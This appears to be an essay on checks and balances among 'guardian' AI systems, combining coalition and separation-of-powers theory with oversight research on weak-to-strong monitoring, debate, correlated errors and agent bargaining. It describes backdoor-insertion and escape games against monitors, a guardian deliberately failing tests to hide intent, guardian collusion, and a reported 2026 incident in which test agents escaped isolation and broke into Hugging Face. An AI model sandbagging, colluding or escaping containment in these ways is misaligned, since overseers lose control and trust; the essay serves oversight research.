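Suppose four guardians have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest has just under half of the total of 22. The other three have 12 between them, which is enough to remove it, and they can do so safely because they form a stable trio. The strongest could try to win over the guardian with strength 5 by promising to share power, but that guardian has no reason to believe the promise, since the strongest could break it as soon as the other two were gone. Acemoglu and colleagues give general conditions under which the most powerful individuals end up outside the ruling group.

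In the model, when α is one half, a group of nearly equal members is stable only if its size is 2ᵏ − 1 (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on). A group of four is unstable because any three members have a majority and can hold together. Three can also remove the other two from a group of five, and the strongest three in a group of six have just over half of its strength. Three out of seven have only about 43%, and a group of four, five or six would not hold together, so all seven stay. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

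Equal strength is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for stability in this model. Four nearly equal guardians would lose a member, while four with strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 6.5 would stay together. The strongest of these is slightly weaker than the other three combined, and any three that could take over include one strong enough to dominate the other two afterwards.

Three guardians are stable whenever the strongest is weaker than the other two combined, which is the standard of no overmatch. Even strengths of 1, 100 and 100.5 pass, because the weakest guardian can decide a contest between the other two. But if the strongest grew by only 1%, it would rule alone. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest would have to grow by more than 40%, and in a nearly equal trio it would have to double. A designer who cannot measure strength exactly, or expects it to change, therefore still has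 a reason to keep three guardians close to equal.

### Adding a guardian or raising the threshold

In the model, adding one member to a stable group always makes it unstable when α is one half. The existing members can remove the newcomer and return to their previous arrangement if together they outweigh it, and the newcomer can remove them all if it outweighs them. Losing a member also makes a stable group unstable, because if the remaining group were stable, the original group could not have been. Shutting down one of three faulty guardians could therefore leave two that are no longer safe together.

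The Roman alliance of Julius Caesar, Pompey and Crassus fits this pattern. Crassus died in 53 BC, and Caesar and Pompey were at war within about four years. The next triumvirate fits less well, since Octavian pushed Lepidus out while Mark Antony was still a powerful rival. Two cases are too few to test the model, especially when nobody can quantify the participants' strengths.

Raising the share of strength needed to remove a member can make some members less secure. Suppose guardians with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 need more than 60% of the total strength instead of more than half. The 4 and the 5 together have 75%, so they can remove the 3. The 5 then has only about 56% of the remaining strength, which is too little to remove the 4. The 4 can therefore join the plot safely, whereas under the majority rule the 5 could remove it next. All three are secure again only if the threshold is 75% or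 higher, because no pair has more than 75% of the strength.

In the running example, the enforcement guardian and the AI-development guardian might jointly declare the biological guardian defective and cut off its data. The AI-development guardian would have a reason to refuse if the same thing could happen to it. The designers would remove that reason if they gave those two guardians strong protection against each other but gave the biological guardian none.

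### What if guardians do not want power?

These conclusions rest on assumptions that may fit a set of AI systems less well than they fit a junta. They assume that all members want power, that no promise binds them, and that everyone knows everyone else's strength. They also assume that strengths add up, so that members with strengths of 3 and 4 always have a combined strength of 7.

If guardians did not want power, a set with strengths of 3, 4 and 10 might work well for years. The strongest could rule alone but would not want to. Humans would then be relying on the design of its goals, as they would with a single guardian, and the checks would add little protection.

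Without such motives, a balanced set could also be less stable. The guardians with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 restrain one another because each fears being next. If the 4 did not care whether it stayed in power, the 5 might persuade it that the 3 was malfunctioning and that removing it would serve humanity. The 4 might agree in good faith and then give way when the 5 turned on it. Madison wanted officials to have a personal motive for defending their offices, and the model shows why a guardian might need a similar one. The difficulty is making a guardian strongly attached to its own checks without making it want other powers.

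Binding promises would also weaken the restraint. If two guardians could inspect each other's code and verify a commitment to share power permanently, they could remove the third without fearing each other. A technology that helped guardians trust one another might therefore make collusion easier.

### The balance of power among states

International relations offers another comparison, since no higher authority enforces agreements between states. *System stability and the balance of power*, a chapter by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose in a book first published in 1989, begins with Quincy Wright's 1942 definition of a balance of power as a system in which every state remains convinced that aggression would meet "an invincible combination of the others." This adds a condition about belief to the standard of no overmatch, because the others' combined strength does little to deter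 a would-be aggressor that thinks they will stay apart.

Niou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state could lose its sovereignty. It has resource stability if the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others. In their basic model, an alliance with more than half of all resources can defeat the rest and take their resources.

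A state is then safe from elimination if some alliance would win with it and lose without it. Among states with resources of 1, 4, 4 and 4, no alliance needs the smallest, because any two of the others have a majority without it and any one of them falls short even with it. Among states with 1, 100 and 100.5, the smallest can survive because either of the others has a majority with it but not alone.

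The two models disagree about the group with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. Acemoglu and colleagues predict that the three weaker members will remove the strongest. In the model of states, all four can survive, because each is needed for some winning alliance and a threatened state can give up resources to end the threat. For example, suppose three states have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and the two stronger ones threaten the weakest. The weakest can transfer one unit to the strongest, which then has 6, exactly half of the total. The others cannot defeat a state with half of all resources, and they will not help it gain more, because with more than half it could defeat them both. The strongest can therefore accept the offer and stop, and the weakest survives with 2.

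A guardian that survived in this way could still fail at its job. If the biological guardian kept its place by giving the enforcement guardian some of its access to laboratories, there would still be three guardians, but the enforcement guardian would have encroached on the biological guardian's powers with that guardian's consent. Lasting checks require something closer to resource stability, in which guardians cannot trade away their powers under threat.

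Fuller versions of the theory allow for growth in resources, preventive war, losses from war and geography. When states grow at different rates, one that expects to fall behind has a reason to attack while it still can, even if the present balance looks safe. Guardian AIs that improve at different rates could face the same problem.

### When both bodies have to agree

Equality plays a much smaller part in a well-known economic model of democratic government. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) treats a constitution as an incomplete contract, which sets out who may decide but leaves officials room to abuse their power. In the model, the threat of being voted out does not restrain officials enough. Separating the executive from the legislature helps only with appropriate checks and balances, which give the two bodies conflicting interests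 but require both to agree on policy.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an official can either seize 100 at once and lose office, or take a smaller amount, r, every term and stay in office. If he values each term at nine-tenths of the one before, taking r every term is worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r + ..., or 10r. Voters can stop him from seizing the 100 by dismissing anyone who takes more than 10, but they must accept losing 10 every term.

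Now suppose there are two officials and either can seize the whole 100 without the other's consent. The voters have to leave each of them about 10 to keep him honest, so they lose about 20 a term, twice as much as with one official. If a seizure needs the consent of both, and they would split the proceeds, each compares 50 now with 10r later. The voters can then leave each of them 5 and lose 10 in all, the same as with one official. They do better than that when the second official would get nothing from the seizure and would lose office over it. He would refuse his consent, so the first could not act, and the voters would no longer need to buy off either one.

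The result of this calculation depends on the requirement of consent and the conflict of interest, not on the officials' relative strength. This supports using the power to block as a standard, though a right to block does little good if its holder gains from saying yes. In the related *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, Persson and colleagues argue that voters can align the weaker body's interests with their own, and that the rules for appointing officials must prevent collusion. Separation can also reveal information that officials have and voters lack. A human council might likewise learn more if two guardians with opposing interests had to explain their disagreements to it.

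But the model assumes that the consent rule holds. If the constitution says that both bodies must agree, then in the model neither can act alone, so authority and strength are the same thing. Madison's complaint about parchment barriers was that authority and strength often differ. In the coalition model, at the other extreme, the only rules are those that strength can enforce. Guardian AIs would fall somewhere between the two models, because equipment such as a two-signature lock can enforce a consent rule until someone finds a way round it. The guardians' relative strength matters less when this equipment is more reliable.

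### Does "balance" mean anything?

Some legal scholars doubt that anyone can put ideas like these into practice. In *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* (2001), Magill argues that scholars have no account of the ideal balance between branches, no way to measure how power is distributed at a given time, and no method for predicting how a new arrangement will change that distribution. Magill also argues that a branch is a collection of people and offices that want different things, rather than a single actor with a single interest.

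Magill also argues that in disputed cases there is no principled way to tell legislative, executive and judicial power apart. US law allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to license hydropower dams when this is in the public interest. If the commission requires every applicant to report how its dam would affect fisheries, it is carrying out the law but also making a general rule that binds a whole class of people. Magill points out that Madison admitted nobody had defined the three kinds of power with enough certainty. This is a problem for any standard based on encroachment, because we have to know where a branch's powers end before we can say that another branch has taken them. If the biological guardian told every laboratory to keep records of its DNA orders, some people would call that investigation and others legislation.

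Eric Posner, Vermeule's co-author, reached a similar conclusion in *Balance‐of‐Powers Arguments, the Structural Constitution, and the Problem of Executive "Underenforcement"* (2016), which examines possible theories of the balance of powers and rejects them all as unworkable and normatively implausible. He argues that judges and scholars should instead ask directly whether a change in government is likely to improve policy.

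The Regulatory Review's *Is Balance of Power a Useful Doctrine?* reports an example that Posner gave at a symposium in 2015. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed a law that allowed an independent counsel to investigate government officials. The law appeared to weaken the president, but a president who had just won a war might gain more power from the victory than the law took away, and the public might turn against the investigations. The law could even strengthen the president if people trusted him more because they thought he was less likely to get away with abuses. Posner concluded that political context determines how power is distributed, and that a change in context can drastically alter the distribution even when the rules stay the same.

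These objections seriously weaken equal strength as a standard, because nobody can tell whether two branches are equal without a common scale. They matter much less for the power to block, which can be tested by asking whether a particular branch can complete a particular action after another has objected. Nobody had to put a number on the presidency's strength to see that Nixon had lost his fight with Congress over spending. This test does not identify the ideal balance, but a designer who only wants to prevent domination does not need to know it.

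Posner's alternative has some of the same problems. Judging whether a new arrangement will improve policy requires predicting how officials will use the powers it gives them, and his own example shows how hard that is. His earlier claim that the president dominates Congress and the courts is also a judgement about how power is distributed, and it makes sense only if people can recognise large differences in power. He may still be right that nobody can measure small shifts in the balance.

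Magill's point about divided branches applies less well to AI. She argues that the many officials who share in government have such varied incentives that they are very unlikely to collude to concentrate power. A guardian AI might run as thousands of copies of one system with the same goals and training. It would be much closer to a single actor than Congress is, so it would make more sense to speak of its strength and interests. But people would also have less of the protection that Magill expects from disagreement inside a branch.

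### Would AI strength be easier to measure?

The relative strength of AI systems is easier to measure than that of branches of government, because a laboratory can repeat a contest between two systems, with small changes, as often as its budget allows. Nobody can rerun the clash between Nixon and Congress. The laboratory can use the results to give each system an Elo rating, and then use the ratings to calculate each side's chance of winning.

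A single score may still mislead, because strength depends on the task. These invented scores describe the three guardians in the running example:

| Guardian | Acting on machines | Spotting hidden clauses | Persuading the council | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6.3 |
| AI-development | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Biological | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The average strengths of the two watching guardians add up to 8, compared with 6.3 for the enforcement guardian, so by this measure they are not overmatched. But in a struggle over machines, the enforcement guardian has 10 to their 5. Although it would do badly in an argument about hidden clauses, it could avoid that argument by acting on the machines first. A designer therefore has to compare strengths on the task that would decide a conflict, and the stronger party may be able to choose that task.

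Ratings based on contests have a related weakness. Suppose guardian A gets past B's checks in 70% of their contests, B gets past C's in 70%, and C gets past A's in 70%, with the other guardian winning the rest. If every pair meets equally often, each guardian wins half of its contests, so all three have the same Elo rating. The ratings then predict an even contest in every pairing, even though each guardian has one rival that beats it 70% of the time.

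A designer also can't assume that the strengths of allied guardians add up. If two watching guardians each notice 60% of dangerous clauses and their mistakes are independent, together they notice 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If they share the same training and miss the same clauses, they still notice only 60%. Both the coalition model and the standard of no overmatch rely on combined strength, so the balance could depend as much on how different the guardians are as on how capable each one is.

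Some of a guardian's strength would also come from outside the system that a laboratory can test. A biological guardian that had just stopped a pandemic would be like Posner's victorious president. The council might trust it more and question its requests less, even though its software and formal powers had not changed.

A test of one particular check avoids many of these problems. Engineers could build a copy of the internet exchange with its two-signature lock and have the enforcement guardian try to take control after the biological guardian objected. They would learn how often the block held, which is what the council needs to know, without having to rate either guardian's overall strength. They would have to repeat the test whenever either guardian changed. If the lock held, that would also be weaker evidence if the enforcement guardian could tell it was being tested, because a guardian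 that planned to break the lock later would have a good reason to fail the test on purpose.

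## How well can a weaker AI check a stronger one?

Researchers can already stage contests in which one AI system tries to catch another misbehaving, and they can vary how far apart the two are in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with four different games to find out how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. ("Scalable oversight" is the field's term for methods that let weaker supervisors oversee stronger systems.)

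In each game, Engels and colleagues set an overseer, the Guard, against a system trying to defeat oversight, the Houdini. Both are large language models, and there are no draws. They used up to 14 models in each game and matched every model as Guard against every model as Houdini. Each model has a separate rating for each role in each game, because a model that deceives well may be poor at spotting deception.

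### What a gap in ratings does to a check

The ratings are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If D is the overseen system's rating minus the overseer's, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

| Overseer's deficit (D) | 10^(D/400) | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 36% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 24% |
| 400 | 10 | 9% |

A 100-point deficit weakens the overseer's check but doesn't eliminate it. A 400-point deficit leaves very little of it, and at 800 points the overseer wins about one contest in a hundred.

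The top row matters just as much for guardian AIs. If the biological guardian and the enforcement guardian had equal ratings in a contest over hidden clauses, the biological guardian would miss half of them. To catch nine in ten, it would need a lead of about 380 points, and to catch 99 in a hundred, about 800. It could get that lead by being much more capable, or the designers could provide it by choosing rules that favour the overseer, such as a requirement to state every plan in a short standard form.

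### From general ability to skill at one task

Because strength depends on the task, Engels and colleagues model the link between general ability and skill at a particular task as a curve with three parts:

- Below some minimum of general ability, a system cannot do the task at all, and small improvements make no difference. A toddler loses every game of chess.
- In the middle range, skill at the task rises in a straight line with general ability.
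- Above some higher level, extra ability brings no further benefit. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw.

If g is general ability and the middle range runs from g₁ to g₂, then within that range

task rating = lowest rating + α × (g − g₁).

The slope, α, is the number of task points a system gains for each point of general ability. General ability was measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers.

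The first test of the curve used a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted shape, with some irregularities among the weaker models. The curve flattened at the top once models found the winning strategy.

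A weaker guardian benefits when extra intelligence stops improving performance at a task. For example, a fairly simple system can master checking whether a command carries two valid signatures, and a far more intelligent one could not do it any better. The more intelligent system could still attack in another way, such as by stealing a signature.

In the middle range, how much a gap in general ability hurts the overseer depends on the slope, which is the number of task points gained per point of general ability. Suppose an overseer and the system it oversees are evenly matched at a task, and the system then gains 200 points of general ability. If the slope for its side of the task is 0.25, it gains 50 task points, and the overseer still wins 43% of the time. If the slope is 2, it gains 400 task points, and the overseer wins only 9% of the time.

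### Who gains more from extra ability?

In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to work out which of the six players is secretly the Mafia. The Mafia eliminates one player each night, and during the day everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect. When AI models played the game, with the villagers as overseers, more capable models did better in both roles, but extra capability improved the villagers' detection more than the Mafia's deception.

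In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, who is the overseer, then picks a side from the transcript. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed with capability. Engels and colleagues expected this result for debaters because the two sides work against each other. On the fourth set, neither the judges' nor the debaters' ratings changed much with capability.

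In the third game, Backdoor Code, the overseen model inserts a hidden fault into a working program, and the overseer has to say whether the program is suspicious. The rules favoured the overseer, and even the strongest overseen models won little more than half of their contests against the weakest overseers. But greater general ability helped the overseen models much more than the overseers, which improved only slightly.

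In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to win people's trust and escape, while a monitoring AI tries to stop it. Both send five planned actions to a third model, the Narrator, which decides what happens. After five rounds, the Narrator judges whether the AI has escaped. Engels and colleagues ran 50 of these games for each pair of models. The monitor's results improved with its capability, but the escaping AI's did not.

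The same gap in general ability can therefore be nearly harmless or very harmful, depending on the task. Rough parity matters most where general ability helps the overseen side more than the overseer, as it did in Backdoor Code. In such tasks, a constant gap becomes less safe as both sides improve. Suppose two guardians of equal general ability start out evenly matched at the task, and each point of general ability adds 1 task point to concealment and half a point to detection. If both improve by 200 points, the detector falls 100 task points behind and wins 36% of the time instead of 50%, even though the two are still equal in general ability.

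Debate and Wargames suggest that designers may do better to improve the overseer than to hold back the system it watches. If that system barely gets better at the game as its general capability grows, a stronger version is hardly more dangerous than a weak one, and the result depends mainly on whether the overseer is good enough at its job.

In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because they more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models, so part of the steep slope reflected ordinary programming skill. Models have become much better programmers since early 2025, so that part of the advantage may have disappeared. The game cannot show whether models then start to get better at hiding faults.

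### Oversight in a chain

If a direct check across a wide gap is nearly hopeless, a series of smaller steps might work better. A trusted weak system checks one that is slightly stronger. If the stronger system passes, it becomes the trusted checker for the next one up, and so on to the top. Every step has to succeed, since a system that wrongly passes would be in charge of the next check. The overall chance of success is therefore

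P = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ,

where each p is the overseer's chance of winning at one step.

Splitting oversight into more steps narrows the gap at each step, but each added step is another chance of failure. Whether adding steps helps depends on whether the task favours the overseer when both sides have equal general ability. Suppose the system being overseen is 800 points ahead in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of task ability on both sides. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage at equal general ability, a direct check leaves it 400 points behind, and it succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, the overseer is 200 points ahead at every step and succeeds at each 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. Without the task advantage, the direct check succeeds about 1% of the time and the four-step chain only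 0.3%.

Engels and colleagues derived the same pattern in general form. Where the task favours the overseen side, one step is best. They then applied the method to their four games, tried every number of steps from 1 to 20, and reported the best result for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Which side gained more from general ability | Best chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
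| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely a check, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. It looks much better than the figures for the other games, but random play almost never wins those. The low figure for Wargames shows that a favourable slope is not enough when the overseer starts from a weak position.

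These figures describe one pass up the chain, and guardians would have to keep passing such tests. If every failure is permanent, a check that works 90% of the time will more likely than not have failed within seven rounds. A check that works 99% of the time reaches that point after 69 rounds. Engels and colleagues mention for comparison that US safety standards for nuclear reactors call for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year.

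The percentages are much less certain than the general pattern. The 14 models spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines beyond the observed data. The calculation also assumes that neither side's skill levels off and that the steps are independent. The strongest models in the study were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and much more capable systems now exist.

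Engels and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The overseen models deceived because they were instructed to, which may differ from deception by a system that has its own reasons. The games were simple, and voters on Chatbot Arena may prefer pleasant answers to intelligent ones. Wargames also tested storytelling as much as escape, and a model that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out. In 12% of the transcripts, for example, the Narrator invented the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate.

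### When a strong critic helps a weak judge

Debate experiments test whether a weak judge does better when a strong system has to answer a critic of similar strength. They closely resemble the running example, in which the council rules on one guardian's objection to another's plan.

The early results were discouraging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate did not significantly beat asking the weak judge directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. It credits Irving and Askell with the idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. This resembles the flat bottom of the three-part curve, where a system is too weak for small improvements to matter.

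*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found clearer benefits from debate under certain conditions. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed and why. The model did not have to argue against its own judgement in either role. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was correct. The study compared this setup with "consultancy", in which only the first side argues.

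They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The last column shows the change in the judge's score, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to spotting right answers and spotting wrong ones.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone (strong model / judge) | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
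| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance, and with a simpler prompt the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. The size of the gap between the strong model and the judge did not determine how much the judge gained. Gemini 3 Flash was 50 percentage points behind its partner at solving the puzzles and still gained 14 points from the critic, while the judge gpt-oss-20B was less than nine percentage points behind and gained almost nothing.

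Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to test the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the three successful pairs, with a critic present, the judge had checked the answer itself in at least 91% of the sampled cases where its verdict was correct. For gpt-oss-20B, this figure fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. It seems to have reported the critic's objection as another opinion instead of testing it.

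Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, adding a second independent advocate for the answer did not close the gap, so the judges needed an objection rather than just more argument.

For a system of guardians, this suggests that rough parity matters more between the system that proposes a plan and its critic than between either of them and the judge. A judge can be much weaker if it can test specific claims. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and that their two conditions may partly reflect the general ability of the models. Their tasks also had answers that a computer could verify, whereas whether a plan to control an internet exchange is excessive is much less clear-cut. The experiments included no attempts to fool the judge.

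*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a harder setting, in which one of the two debaters always had to defend a false statement. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, and the topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

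In these debates, the debater arguing for the correct answer was as capable as its opponent, but this did not keep the weakest judge from being misled. Adding a critic as strong as the AI being checked may even make the check worse if the judge cannot tell a good argument from a bad one.

### Mistakes that checkers share

An overseer can also fail because it makes the same mistake as the system it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

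Models from the same company, with the same basic architecture or of similar size tended to share more errors. But models from different companies did not always err independently. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, architecture and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure. They began from the fact that accurate models agree a good deal by chance. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A simple measure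 of similarity removes this chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If those two models in fact matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to factor in the models' confidence. By this measure, models from different developers made more similar mistakes the more capable they were.

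Making guardians equally strong by building each one at the frontier of ability may give them the same blind spots. Two guardians that can resist each other would then approve the same bad plan. The evidence is correlational and comes mostly from exam-style questions, so it does not show that greater ability causes shared blind spots or that they would extend to judging plans.

Models also tend to overrate models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. The scores correlated strongly with similarity to the judge (0.84 on average), and the link remained significant for every judge after they controlled for actual accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model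 scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

A weaker checker can also underrate good work. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A weak guardian with the power to block plans might therefore stop sound ones because it could not follow them, as well as let through bad ones whose faults it shared.

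Even a small model can be useful when it differs from a stronger one. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from smaller models specially trained for each task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and the gains were larger where the two models made different mistakes. A specialised guardian with less general ability might likewise notice things a stronger one misses.

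Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges, instructing about half the judges to start from a true belief about the topic and the rest from a false one. After hearing a debate, the judges discussed it with one another. In panels of seven made from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels made from seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which may be due to chance.

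Copies in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer (16.5% of the time) than a wrong one (8.6%). In mixed panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Moving from three judges to seven did not significantly improve the results, and requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Three guardians that vote separately might therefore be safer than three that confer until they agree, especially if they are closely related models.

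### Bargaining between unequal agents

A stronger guardian might be able to negotiate its way out of a check instead of defeating it. Suppose the biological guardian objects to permanent control of the internet exchange, and the enforcement guardian offers a one-year limit. The biological guardian might accept terms that a better negotiator would have refused.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, and nobody could intervene once the bargaining began. In two of the market's four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

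People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their Haiku results. The goods were cheap and the market was a friendly one among colleagues, but the finding is worrying for a council that relied on its own sense of whether two guardians had struck a fair bargain.

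The stronger side's advantage is less reliable than this experiment suggests. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and price with a seller who did not. Within one company's family, the more capable model usually took the larger share. For instance, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same seller.

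When models from different companies bargained, ability was a poor predictor of which one did better. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' top models, while Google's kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Each model family seemed to have its own bargaining style. Two guardians with equal scores for general ability could therefore still divide every compromise unevenly.

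Ability had a much clearer effect on serious mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend automatic checks on profit for the weaker models. Similarly, a guardian might have a fixed rule against ever agreeing to give up certain powers, whatever it receives in return. A simple program could enforce this rule even if it couldn't bargain.

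An agent's role can also matter. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an experiment with agents that buy and sell consumer goods, found that larger models in the Qwen family got better deals as both buyers and sellers. But the choice of seller affected the results far more than the choice of buyer. When the seller was GPT-3.5, the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6% on the measure of negotiating strength.

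Knowing more about the other side does not always help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about what their partners valued. The agents understood it early and accurately, but did not reliably get better deals. They made concessions that suited the partner without getting enough of what they themselves valued in return, and the opening offers strongly influenced the final agreement. A guardian that understood its rivals better than they understood it might therefore gain less from this than expected, at least if it bargained like current models. This weakness may be temporary, since it lies in how the agents use what they know.

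In Liang and Xu's experiments, the instructions told each agent how much to mind a delay, and this assigned patience had the largest influence on how the agents divided the gains. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the design could explain, and ability for only a small part of the rest. A guardian as capable as its rival could still lose most of their bargains if its instructions made it mind every delay and its rival's did not.

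## What happens to a check when one side acts much faster?

A guardian can be as capable as its rival and still fail to restrain it because it is too slow. To prevent lasting harm, the branch that holds a check has to meet a response-time condition:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm cannot be undone.

Suppose the enforcement guardian cuts the power to a laboratory that it suspects of growing a dangerous virus. The laboratory's freezers also hold the region's vaccine stocks, which will spoil in two hours. The biological guardian takes 10 minutes to notice, 30 minutes to work out what is in the freezers and decide to object, and 5 minutes to withdraw its signature, which makes the equipment restore the power. This takes 45 minutes in total, so the vaccines survive.

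The human council meets once a day, so it would respond far too late to an enforcement guardian that might take one consequential action every second. If the guardian starts just after a meeting ends, it will take 86,400 actions before the council can respond. Reviewing them at one minute each, without a break, would take the council 60 days, and by then the guardian would have taken more than five million others. Meeting every hour would let the council respond sooner, but reviewing each action would take just as long. The hour's notice in the running example is meant to prevent this.

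Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar weakness in the European Union's AI Act. They argue that intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools to monitor AI agents and step in when necessary. The paper is a legal analysis of present-day agents, so it doesn't measure how late a regulator would act.

Equal intelligence does not make up for a speed gap. Suppose the biological guardian and the enforcement guardian are copies of the same system, but the enforcement guardian has better hardware and runs 100 times as fast. Either copy would recognise a dangerous clause given enough time, but a plan that takes the enforcement guardian 36 seconds to think through takes the biological guardian an hour. Running 100 enforcement copies at normal speed would create a similar problem, because a single biological guardian would have 100 plans to review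 at once.

Reversibility matters as much as speed. If the enforcement guardian locks a door that nobody needs to use, a council that meets weekly can correct the mistake. But destroying the only samples of a virus does permanent harm at once, so a check is useful only if it comes before the act. Reversible acts can also become irreversible if they go on for too long, as with the freezers, or if later acts build on them.

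### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents outran their human overseers in a real incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave the following dates in a technical report that August:

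| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a security evaluation and advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service. They take it offline. |
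| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security evaluations. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
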